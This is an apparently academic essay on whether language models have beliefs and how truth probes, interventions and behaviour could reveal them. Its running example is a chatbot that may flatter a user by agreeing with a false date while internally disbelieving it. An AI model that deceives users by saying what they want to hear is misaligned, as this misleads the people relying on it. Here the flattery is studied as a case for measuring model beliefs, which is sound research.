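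This is why the definition covers evidence the agent never receives. As Elliott puts it, Karl can be afraid of clowns even if the circus never comes to town. Different pairs may still fit equally well, and Lewis then breaks the tie with limits on what anyone can intelligibly believe or want, which rule out, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

Lewis compared the contents of mental states to the numbers on a temperature scale. People use the numbers to keep track of how hot things are, but water at 90 degrees does not represent the number 90. In the same way, "the Opera House opened in 1973" is a label that an interpreter uses to keep track of what a state does. Karl's whole system of beliefs and desires has to be an internal state that causes his behavior, but it doesn't need to contain a separate item for each belief.

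### Williams's layers

Lewis's interpreter works out perceptions, beliefs and desires together. Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, gives one account of what perceptions and intentions represent and another for beliefs and desires.

In a summary of the book, Williams (2021) starts with a thermostat, which contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms. A given bend represents a given temperature because the strip's function in the thermostat is to bend that far at that temperature. Williams treats perception the same way. A perceptual state represents something round and red if its function is to be caused by round, red things.

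Beliefs are harder to explain because they can be false even when nothing has malfunctioned. Suppose Sally has good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and then it falls. Her belief was false, but nothing in her malfunctioned, so the belief cannot get its content from a function of being caused by the fact it represents. Williams therefore holds that the correct interpretation of the internal states between perception and action is the one that makes the person most rational overall. Pautz (2021) gives the example of Sally picking a tomato. If she had believed it was a chunk of mud and wanted to eat mud, that would explain the picking equally well. But she was looking at something round and red, so she had no good reason to believe it was mud. In Williams's account, language then gets its meaning from beliefs and desires through social conventions.

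It is not clear how this applies to a chatbot. The closest it comes to perceiving the user's claim is processing the words of the message, and those words are better evidence of what the user thinks than of when a building opened. If a rational chatbot would give little weight to the user's confidence, then the sincere interpretation makes this one look gullible.

Internal structure also matters to Williams, who originally required a believer to have a distinct internal state for each belief. Pautz objected that a creature could have the same experiences and dispositions as a human ancestor without having a distinct neural state for each belief, and that it would surely have beliefs too. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams drops the requirement and instead uses internal facts to determine what form an interpretation takes. An interpretation assigns meanings to the word-like parts of a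 creature's internal states if those states are structured like sentences, but has to read them as maps if they are structured like maps. Williams did not want to assume that octopuses or future general AI think in sentences.

### From Karl to chatbots

Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a "real-life task". Chalmers attributes this largely to how little anyone knows about a living person's brain states, and points out that researchers can know almost everything about an AI system's computation. In what he calls computational interpretation, researchers try to work out the system's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers adds facts about the environment because, on many theories, these help determine what a thought is about. For example, a thought may be about water partly because the thinker has interacted with water.

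Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system, which would take these facts as input and produce a running list of the AI system's attitudes. His sample log, for a chess player, records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. Credence is degree of belief. For the Opera House reply, the log might take either of these invented forms:

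| Entry | Sincere reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Give correct information | Please the user |
| Judgment | The Opera House opened before 1970 (credence 0.9) | The Opera House opened before 1970 (credence 0.05) |
| Judgment | The user wants the correct date (credence 0.9) | The user wants agreement (credence 0.95) |
| Action | Agree | Agree |

The two columns differ in both the goal and the judgment about the date. A truth probe gives evidence only about the judgment, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals. So even a perfect truth probe would not show why the chatbot agreed. Chalmers also imagines reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it. Such a log could show whether the reply came from a judgment about the building or one about the user.

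A complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or pigs can fly, and infinitely many similar claims. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, or only the most important ones. He notes that a model's written reasoning, which resembles such a log, is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer.

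Chalmers sorts theories of content by whether they appeal to information or to use. On an information theory, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge has a certain orientation, so on this view they represent that orientation. Probes test for this kind of information. On a use theory, a state represents something because of the processing and behavior it leads to, which interventions test for.

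Research on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, illustrates both information and use. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a few active features out of millions. One feature became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it, and when researchers amplified that feature, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Information and use agree here, but they show only that the feature stands for the bridge, not what the model believes about it. Chalmers stresses that a record of active concepts would be the same for "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

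He reports a widespread view that neither information nor use alone is enough for a complete theory. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several contents possible. This is a reason to combine probes with interventions.

### Weighing a probe against later behavior

An interpreter who accepts internal evidence still has to combine it with her other evidence. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's claim, and she is considering two interpretations of its reply. On A, the chatbot believes the claim and reports its belief sincerely. On B, it disbelieves the claim and says what the user wants to hear. The reply fits both equally well, so it does not help her choose. She starts with a probability of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, perhaps because the chatbot is usually sincere.

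Then the probe classifies the claim as false. Suppose it would do this with probability 0.2 if A were correct and 0.9 if B were. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\Pr(B \mid \text{probe}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

The probe has made B the more likely interpretation. The interpreter then branches the conversation, and in every copy the chatbot still treats the building as open before 1970, even though a wrong date would displease everyone. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.5 if A is correct and 0.01 if B is, which favors A by 50 to 1. If the probe's errors are unrelated to this behavior, she can multiply the odds:

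$$\frac{\Pr(B)}{\Pr(A)} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{50} \approx 0.039$$

B falls to about 0.04, so behavior has overruled the probe. For B to come out ahead again, the middle fraction would have to exceed $50 \times 0.7/0.3$, or about 117. Its present value is 4.5. Improving the probe's 0.9 to a perfect 1 would raise it only to 5. What matters is how often the probe reads "false" when the chatbot believes the claim:

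| Chance of a "false" reading if A is correct | Probability of B after the probe | Probability of B after the later behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 0.0077 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.89 |

The probe would therefore have to make this mistake less than about once in 130 cases. Several weaker probes could also be enough. Four probes as good as the original, all reading "false", would bring B back up to 0.78, but only if their errors were independent, and probes trained on the same statements are likely to make the same mistakes.

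A behavioral interpretationist can accept this whole calculation, treating the probe as a clue to what the chatbot would do elsewhere. The disagreement with Lewis would appear if the interpreter knew everything the chatbot would say and do in every situation, and A and B still fitted equally well. On the behavioral view, a probe could then reveal nothing more about what the chatbot believes, whereas on Lewis's later view the chatbot's internal state could still decide between A and B.

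### How much internal facts can count

Lewis never says how much weight to give an internal finding relative to a pattern of answers. He says the best interpretation is the one that satisfies the principles best overall, but he gives no formula for "overall". Bayes' theorem doesn't settle the weighting, because the probabilities that go into it depend on what belief is. To estimate the 0.2, a behavioral interpretationist would check how often the probe reads "false" in chatbots that consistently act as if the claim were true. Someone who holds Lewis's later view would check how often it reads "false" when the chatbot is not in the state that usually functions as disbelief. The same probe could do badly on the first check and almost perfectly on the second.

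Williams gives a more definite account, in which the internal facts first determine which interpretations are available, and the evidence and dispositions then select among them. Pautz argues that this gives internal facts too much weight. Suppose people think in an inner language, and for ten seconds one person's inner words for red and green trade places throughout her mind. Her experiences and everything she would say or do stay the same. Williams's theory seems to imply that for those ten seconds she was badly wrong about the colors things appeared to have. Pautz finds it clear that her beliefs never changed. That seems right, and a theory that let a hidden swap outweigh everything else about her would lose much of the appeal of interpretationism.

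Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, asks whether such a theory is still interpretationism. Earlier interpreters started from a whole agent and its behavior. Williams's interpreter, at least for humans, assigns contents to word-like symbols inside the agent, guided by how those symbols interact. Chalmers thinks this comes close to inferentialism, the view that a symbol's content depends on the inferences it takes part in. Elliott has a similar doubt about Lewis, who called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires" and took them to be internal causes of behavior. Elliott says Lewis counts as an interpretationist if the term means only that standards of rationality help to define belief.

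That commitment still limits what internal evidence can do. On Lewis's later view, a state counts as disbelief because reading it that way makes the best sense of what the model generally does. An internal finding can therefore overrule a single reply, or even everything the model does in one unusual conversation, but not most of the model's behavior, since that behavior is what makes the state disbelief. Anyone who thinks internal evidence could overrule most of the behavior needs a different account of what gives an internal state its content, such as Fodor's or Dretske's.

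## The view that belief is an internal representation, and four standards for finding one

Representationalists think that what an internal state represents depends on facts such as what it carries information about and what it does inside the system. A state can therefore represent something even if attributing that content to it does not make the best sense of the system's behavior. On this view, the Opera House chatbot could believe that the building opened after 1970 even if interpreting it as believing otherwise would make better sense of its writing.

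### Information and causal role

Fred Dretske began with the way natural things carry information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarize his definition, a state carries the information that $p$ if and only if, under suitable background conditions,

$$\Pr(p \mid \text{state}) = 1$$

A state cannot carry false information in this sense, since $p$ has to be true whenever the state occurs. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske proposed that a mental state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period associated with it. Suppose a child learns to go into a certain state only when a dog is present. Later, a fox at dusk may put her into the same state, and she then mistakes the fox for a dog.

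Dretske also required a representation to play a role in the system's own processing, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information.

A language model has an obvious learning period, because its developers train it and then fix its weights. But its states would rarely meet Dretske's definition exactly, because the training text contains errors, and a state that usually accompanies true statements will accompany some false ones too. Other philosophers require only that the state make $p$ more probable, which is much closer to what a probe measures.

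Jerry Fodor put more weight on what representations cause. He thought they must help produce behavior in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Someone who believes that the bakery shuts at five and that it is now six will conclude that the bakery is shut. For Fodor, those two beliefs are internal states that cause a third, and what the third represents follows from what the first two represent. He also thought that thoughts have reusable parts. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) lists this among his conditions on concepts. For example, the concept of the Opera House would be part of both the thought that it opened in 1973 and the thought that it is in Sydney. Lewis did not require a separate internal item for each belief, let alone for each part of one.

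Fodor explained error differently from Dretske. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted to look like zebras. Fodor held that the thought is about zebras because the mules cause it only because zebras do, while zebras would cause it even if the mules didn't. The same idea applies to truth probes. Suppose a probe has found a state that occurs with true statements and also with well-phrased falsehoods. If the falsehoods produce it only because truths do, the state may stand for truth and sometimes be wrong. If good phrasing would produce it even if truths didn't, it stands for something else. The probe's accuracy score can't distinguish these cases.

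### Why belief may be easier for a representationalist to find

Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to settle whether language models have beliefs if representationalism is true than if interpretationism is. An interpretationist needs behavior that makes sense as the pursuit of goals. Models that write software over many steps provide some of this behavior, but Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user sets the goal, and the model usually starts the next session with no memory of the last. Its training, its developer's instructions and the user's instructions all influence what it does, with no clear order of priority. An apparent goal may be a collection of separate tendencies.

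A representationalist can look for the belief itself inside a model, whose internal states are far easier to examine than a person's. Researchers have traced some of the steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce its answers. Before it writes a line of poetry, features for rhyming words that could end the line become active. Many of the features active for a concept are the same in English, French and Chinese text.

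But Goldstein and Levinstein caution that representationalists also require a belief to play the right role, and that it is unclear whether a state that doesn't stably guide behavior across different prompts can be a belief. Suppose a chatbot has a state that represents 1973 as the opening year, and that state controls its answers to trivia questions but has no effect when it plans a tour or draws up a timeline. Examining the chatbot's internals would reveal the representation but wouldn't settle whether the chatbot has the belief.

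Their argument concerns how easily researchers could find out, so it gives no reason to think representationalism is true. The advantage may also be smaller than it appears. Researchers can read every number in a network without learning what role each one plays, and Herrmann and Levinstein concede that nobody has a good overall picture of how a language model decides what to write. Meanwhile, the behavioral evidence has improved. Smolin and Wilder found that asking a highly capable model for a probability measures fairly well the hidden number that predicts its decisions.

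Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth. This is a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and whose tags help determine the output. The tag would separate believing a claim from merely representing it. On this proposal, the Opera House chatbot believes the user's claim only if it tags that claim as true. Herrmann and Levinstein give four standards for judging whether a candidate tag is enough like belief, and a candidate can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

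### Accuracy

The first standard is that the tags should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. If the tags are all-or-nothing, researchers can count how many are right. If they come in degrees, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy under a strictly proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score, which gives a credence $c$ in a statement the penalty

$$(t - c)^2$$

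where $t$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A scoring rule is strictly proper if people can expect the lowest penalty only by reporting the credence they really have. Someone with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$ for reporting 0.8, and 0.2 for reporting complete certainty. If the penalty were simply the distance between $t$ and $c$, she would expect 0.32 for an honest report and 0.2 for claiming certainty, so exaggeration would pay. A researcher who chose between probes by distance could therefore end up with one that overstated the model's confidence.

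To test for accuracy, a researcher runs the probe on statements whose truth is settled and that she left out of its training. A probe that gives 0.9 to every truth and 0.1 to every falsehood has an average Brier penalty of 0.01, and one that gives 0.5 to everything has a penalty of 0.25. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest also including claims the model could not know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A confident reading on such a claim would count against the probe.

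The standard exists because true beliefs should help explain why language models do so well. Herrmann and Levinstein would see no point in calling a model's tags beliefs if the tags were mostly wrong and this made no difference to its performance.

One could instead require the tags to be reasonable, meaning that they fit the evidence in the model's training data. Herrmann and Levinstein find this philosophically attractive, since developers could in principle deceive a model about everything. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. They also argue that true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, explain success.

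They make an exception for models trained on specially prepared text. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on an encyclopedia that dates every building twenty years too early. The model has a tag that marks "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1953" as true, and this tag drives all its answers about the building. The tag is inaccurate, but it would be strange to deny that the model believes the building opened in 1953. Accuracy is therefore more plausible as a guide to finding beliefs in ordinary models than as part of what makes something a belief.

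Accuracy is not enough even for that purpose, because researchers can check it only on claims whose truth is settled, which excludes claims like "humans have free will". Most settled claims that are true are also widely accepted and easy to verify online, so an accurate probe may be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. A probe trained on "Paris is the capital of France" but on no sentences containing "not" could even succeed simply by detecting that Paris and France go together. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of some published probes on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences.

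### Coherence

Under the second standard, the tags should be consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning, and extend to logical combinations of sentences. If a probe can read the tags on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also be able to read the tag on the two sentences joined by "and".

For tags that come in degrees, consistency means obeying the axioms of probability. No credence is below 0, a claim that must be true gets 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. It follows that

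$$c(\text{not } p) = 1 - c(p)$$

$$c(p) + c(q) - 1 \;\le\; c(p \text{ and } q) \;\le\; \min\{c(p),\, c(q)\}$$

These formulas can be used to check a probe's readings against each other. In the invented example below, the second formula requires the credence for the combined statement to be between 0.85 and 0.90.

| Statement | Coherent readings | Incoherent readings |
|---|---|---|
| The Opera House is in Sydney | 0.95 | 0.95 |
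| The Opera House opened after 1970 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The Opera House did not open after 1970 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| It is in Sydney and opened after 1970 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| It opened after 1970 and is in Sydney | 0.87 | 0.40 |

With the second set of readings, a researcher would not know what to say the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein want the standard partly so that researchers can understand the model as viewing the world in roughly one way. They also want a measurement of belief to depend on a sentence's meaning and not its wording. Most theories of rational belief also require something like probabilistic consistency.

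The philosopher James Joyce gave a well-known argument for that requirement, and *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that the Opera House opened after 1970 and 0.6 that it did not. These add up to 1.4, which breaks the axioms. The first row of this table gives the total Brier penalty for these two credences, and the second row gives the total for a pair that obeys the axioms.

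| Credences | Penalty if it opened after 1970 | Penalty if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whichever way the facts turn out. Joyce proved that for any credences that violate the axioms, there are others that obey them and are more accurate in every possible situation, and that credences that obey the axioms have no such alternative. So anything that aims at accurate credences has a reason to make them coherent.

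Hofweber and colleagues also offer a way to measure a model's credences without a probe. They ask the model whether $p$ is the case and look at the probabilities it gives to different answers:

$$c(p) = \frac{\Pr(\text{assent})}{\Pr(\text{assent}) + \Pr(\text{dissent})}$$

Suppose "yes", "sure" and similar answers have a total probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents have 0.15, and evasive answers have the rest. The credence is then $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$. A researcher can test these credences for coherence, as she can a probe's readings. But Hofweber and colleagues say that the credences measure only revealed belief, and that the method fails for a model that can lie. In the sycophantic conversation, the method would count the chatbot's agreement as its belief.

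Unlike accuracy, coherence can be tested without knowing what is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Because coherence doesn't depend on what is true, it is also too weak to identify belief. For example, a detailed and consistent novel might have the Opera House opening in 1960. A model could have a perfectly coherent tag for what is true in that novel without believing any of it.

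### Uniformity

The third standard requires the model to represent truth the same way for every subject, so that one method of reading it works for all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein mention subjects as different as the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the qualities that make someone good at a job. If truth lay in one direction in activation space for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the model would fail this standard, because a researcher would need to know a statement's subject before she could tell whether the model represented it as true.

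The natural test is to train a probe on some subjects and try it on others. The toy probe from earlier, which scores activations by $2a_1 + a_2 - 4.5$, was trained on statements about cities, numbers and animals. Suppose that true statements about plants produce activations near (3, 2) and false ones near (0, 1). The probe gives the true statements a probability of about 0.97 and the false ones about 0.03, so the representation is uniform across these subjects. Suppose instead that true statements about plants are near (1, 4) and false ones near (3, 0). The model still separates them clearly, but both score about 1.5, so the probe gives both a probability of about 0.82.

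Uniformity matters because researchers most want to know what a model believes where they can't check the answer. Suppose a company uses a model to interview job applicants, and the model rejects one with a polite reason. Nobody knows how well that applicant would have done. But if the model represents truth the same way in every subject researchers have tested, they have some reason to trust the probe when they apply it to the model's judgment of this applicant.

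Herrmann and Levinstein allow for more than one direction or layer. Probes tend to be more accurate on logically complex sentences at later layers, perhaps because the model evaluates the parts before the whole. A method would satisfy the standard if it predicted which direction and layer to use for each kind of sentence and worked across topics.

However, a representation can be uniform without representing truth. For example, a model could track how widely people accept a claim, and do so in the same way for claims about cities, plants and job applicants.

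### Use

The last standard is that the model should tend to use the tags, in a role appropriate for belief, to work out what to write. It comes from the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action. In one test that Herrmann and Levinstein imagine, a user who wants to save money is choosing between two similar record players, one for \$50 and one for \$75. Researchers shift the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsity. If the model then recommends the \$75 record player because it is cheaper, the tag passes the test. If its advice doesn't change, the model probably wasn't using the tag. If it writes nonsense, the edit has probably damaged something else.

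Many states that affect a model's output are not beliefs. For example, a state that represents whether a noun is singular or plural determines whether the model writes "is" or "are", but it doesn't mark any sentence as true. So showing that a model uses a state is not enough to show that the state is a belief.

It is also harder to test than it looks. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that more true beliefs would make an honest model more informative and a deceptive one better at deceiving. A researcher therefore needs some idea of what the model is trying to do before predicting how an edit will change its output. Researchers who look inside the network thus face the same difficulty as those who interpret behavior, which is that beliefs explain behavior only in combination with desires.

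Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the standard should say more about what kind of use counts. He proposes that a state must play a causal part in the mechanism behind a behavior, and that the behavior must persist under small changes in circumstances. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the inks, because nothing a driver does with the map concerns them. Robust behavior need not be successful. A driver who consistently lines up the map's compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still represents the city. Requiring robustness also makes Goldstein and Levinstein's caution more precise, because a state that affects answers to only one wording of a question would fail the standard.

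### Harding's three criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein compare their standards with three criteria that Harding proposes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* for representations of linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

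Harding measures information by how much the activations $h$ reduce uncertainty about the property $Z$:

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

If half of a set of statements are true, the uncertainty $H(Z)$ about whether any one is true is 1 bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time, for truths and falsehoods alike, leaves about 0.47 bits of that uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this criterion corresponds to accuracy, but a probe that is *wrong* 90% of the time shows that the activations carry just as much information, since anyone could reverse its verdicts. Accuracy therefore means little until researchers settle how to read the tag, and the uniformity standard stops them from choosing a new reading for each subject.

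Harding's test for use has two parts. First, researchers edit the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings as before. Second, the output should get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number moves both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was", the edit has probably disturbed something else.

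The second part of the test would be valuable for truth, because true statements are so often widely accepted. An edit that changed the truth reading but not the acceptance reading would show which of them the model was relying on. However, researchers can only test for rival properties they have already thought of.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could test this by correcting that representation and seeing whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein think representations of truth need no separate criterion for misrepresentation, since any tag that can mark something as true or false can be wrong. Yetman rejects the criterion even for representation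 in general, because misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. A driver who stays on Toronto's highways would do as well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly as with a perfect map.

### What the standards owe to interpretationism

Two of the standards for internal states, accuracy and coherence, come from accounts of how an interpreter assigns beliefs. Accuracy is closely related to the principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter need not assume that a speaker is right about monetary policy, and Herrmann and Levinstein likewise test a model's tags on statements that should be easy for it. Lewis's version of charity is closer to the reasonableness standard that Herrmann and Levinstein rejected, because it allows Karl the mistakes that anyone with his evidence would make. Davidson and Lewis also required believers to be coherent. Davidson thought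 that a state which fitted with nothing else in a person's mind would not be a belief.

The uniformity standard has no such origin. Interpretationists do not care how a believer stores its beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the standard goes against the spirit of theories like interpretationism. They defend it on the practical ground that representations that varied unpredictably would be of little use to anyone trying to measure a model's beliefs. They apply the same reasoning to the whole project, so a state that played the role of belief inside a model would not meet their requirements if researchers could not interpret or measure it.

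This is hard to accept as an account of what belief is. Suppose a model represents truth differently for each of a thousand subjects, and a laboratory then invents a method that can read all of these representations. Herrmann and Levinstein would call the representation uniform relative to the new method. But nothing inside the model has changed, and surely a model can't acquire beliefs because a laboratory has invented a better way to read it. Even Dennett, who ties belief to patterns that help observers predict behavior, counts a pattern as real whether or not anyone has found it.

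Herrmann and Levinstein can reasonably reply that they set out to say when it is fruitful to treat a state as a belief, and that they allow that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity then works best as a condition for measuring beliefs. A model that fails it may still have beliefs, but researchers can't read them in general with the methods they have.

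Some uniformity may also be useful to the model itself, not just to researchers. To conclude that the Opera House opened after 1970, a model can combine a fact about the building with a fact about numbers. The part of the network that draws the conclusion has to take account of the tags on both facts, which is easier to learn if the tags have a common form. So a model that reasons well across many subjects probably has some uniformity, though a simple probe may not be able to read the form its components rely on.

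### False beliefs and changing beliefs

Training a probe on statements labeled true or false makes it harder to detect a model's false beliefs. If the model believes a popular myth that the training set labels "false", training will push the probe away from tracking what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend starting with claims the model almost certainly has right, and looking for false beliefs only once the method is reliable.

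Suppose researchers train a probe without any statements about fish, and it classifies "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" as true. The probe may have misread the model. But if the probe is reliable about other animals, if the model tells pet owners that goldfish can't get bored, and if shifting the model's internal representation of the statement toward falsity changes that advice, the better explanation is that the model believes the myth. The standards of uniformity and use allow researchers to distinguish a model's false belief from a probe's error.

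The standards apply to a model's beliefs at one time, whereas people's beliefs also tend to last. The standard Bayesian rule is that after learning $E$, a person's new credence in any claim should equal the old credence in that claim given $E$:

$$c_{\text{new}}(p) = c_{\text{old}}(p \mid E)$$

Suppose the chatbot starts with a credence of 0.05 that the Opera House opened before 1970, and then learns that the user is sure it did. If users are three times as likely to be sure of such a claim when it is true as when it is false, the chatbot's credence should rise to about 0.14. A credence of 0.9 would be justified only if users were 171 times as likely to be sure when the claim is true. If a probe's reading jumped that far because a user sounded confident, the state it measures would not be changing as a reasonable belief would.

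Herrmann and Levinstein decline to make stability a fifth standard. They see no reason to expect a model's beliefs to stay stable while training is still changing its weights, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality places any requirements on beliefs over time. They think it may be fair to expect some stability within a conversation, and that the question will matter more for models with lasting memory. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats stability as a matter of degree, which would fit how the other standards work.

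Too much stability would also be a problem. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that someone believes something only if they can revise it when they meet strong evidence against it. A deployed model's weights don't change in response to evidence, which seems to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that its activations change as it reads a conversation, so it could have active beliefs that meet Helton's condition, even if its stored representations do not.

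### Whether a belief has to aim at truth

According to Hofweber and colleagues, a state might satisfy all four standards and still not be a belief. They distinguish belief from other representations by what counts as getting it right. For example, someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who imagines it has not made a mistake just because it is false.

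Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states that are defective simply because they are false. The model may well represent the world, and its picture may be mostly true. But if a simpler, less accurate picture predicted the text better, its inaccuracy would not be a defect. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system can track truth as a means to another end. This does not answer the argument, because Hofweber and colleagues accept the point but deny that truth becomes the standard for a state just because tracking truth is useful.

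Further training can give a model's internal states the function of being true if developers reward truthful answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think these states can then be beliefs. The same could happen if developers deliberately train a model on true text or connect it to a camera. They raise the worry that the people who rate a model's answers reward what they *think* is true. This probably doesn't rule out beliefs, since children learn from fallible parents and still form them.

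The account also changes what an incoherent set of tags would show. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that incoherence makes a state less like belief. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who breaks the rules of rationality, from a toaster, which isn't subject to those rules. A model trained for truthfulness could be like the person. But it also learned from text full of contradictions, so its inconsistencies might show only that it learned the text well. To tell the difference, researchers would need to train models on text whose consistency they control.

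If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a complete description of a network would not always settle whether it has beliefs. Two networks could have identical weights, one because its developers trained it for truthfulness and the other because training it to predict text happened to produce them. Every probe, intervention and circuit analysis would give the same results for both. A researcher would have to consult the training records to learn which network had beliefs.

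## The view that a conflict may leave no single answer, or more than one believer

Each account so far gives a researcher a way to decide what the chatbot believes about the Opera House when its reply and the probe disagree. On two other views, she does not have to choose between them. The first is that the chatbot may neither clearly believe nor clearly fail to believe that the building opened before 1970. The second is that the reply and the probe are evidence about different believers, such as a language model and a character it is playing.

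### In-between belief

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a man who gradually forgets another person's name. Perhaps at forty he can recall the name after a moment's thought, at sixty he only recognizes it when someone else mentions it, and at eighty it means nothing to him. There was no day on which he stopped believing that this was the person's name. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel argues that states between believing and not believing are common, and that an account of belief should allow for them.

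On his own account, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, to believe something is to have roughly the dispositions that typically go with believing it. Someone who believes that the Opera House opened in 1973 will typically give that year when asked, feel surprised by a ticket for a 1968 concert there, and conclude that a singer who died in 1970 never performed there. A person with nearly all of these dispositions believes it, while having only some of them may leave a person somewhere between believing it and not.

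The conflict can also be between what someone says and what they do. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own race were superior. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe the races are equal in this way or that they don't.

An internal finding could not turn such a case into a plain yes or no. Moore (2023) explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it identifies belief with a pattern in surface phenomena. A "deep" account, such as representationalism, identifies belief with whatever causes the pattern. So the state the probe reads might explain why the chatbot has some dispositions, but it would not make up for the missing ones.

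The chatbot gives 1973 when someone asks plainly and an earlier date when a user suggests one. It may have no feelings of surprise, though Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also proposed a modified notion, "belief*", to avoid questions about consciousness. On this account, a list of what the chatbot would say and do in each circumstance describes it completely. The researcher can predict a lot from this list, such as that the chatbot will do well in a quiz and badly with a tourist who suggests an earlier date, and the label "in between" adds almost nothing to it.

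The chatbot in the example answers confidently every time, but which answer it gives depends on the situation. A degree of belief, such as a credence of about 0.5 in the early date, doesn't describe this pattern, because something with that credence should hedge whenever anyone asks.

### Fragments of one mind

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but for a time he didn't notice because he drew on different ones in different situations. On a fragmentation view, a mind can contain several bodies of belief, each fairly coherent and each active under different conditions.

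Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea into a theory of decision-making. One of their examples is the question of which English word ends in "mt". Many people can't answer it, yet they agree at once that "dreamt" does. Asking whether they had the information is too crude, because they had it for one task and not for the other. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person with a family of credence functions, one for each kind of situation in which the person makes a choice. As in Lewis's formula, the value of an action $b$ is an average over possible worlds $w$, but in this simplified version the probabilities $c_k(w)$ are the ones active in situation $k$:

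$$V_k(b) = \sum_w c_k(w)\,U(w, b)$$

Here $U(w,b)$ is how good it would be to do $b$ in world $w$. The desires stay the same across situations, but the credences can change.

For the chatbot, an invented version might look like this:

| Situation | Credence that the Opera House opened before 1970 |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for the date | 0.05 |
| Someone asks for a timeline of famous buildings | 0.05 |
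| A confident user asks it to confirm the early date | 0.90 |
| The same user then asks whether a ticket for a 1968 concert there could be genuine | 0.90 |

The last row distinguishes fragmentation from flattery. If the user is about to buy the ticket, a chatbot that knows the date and wants to please should warn that the ticket is a forgery. A chatbot whose active credences have changed should instead say that the ticket could be genuine.

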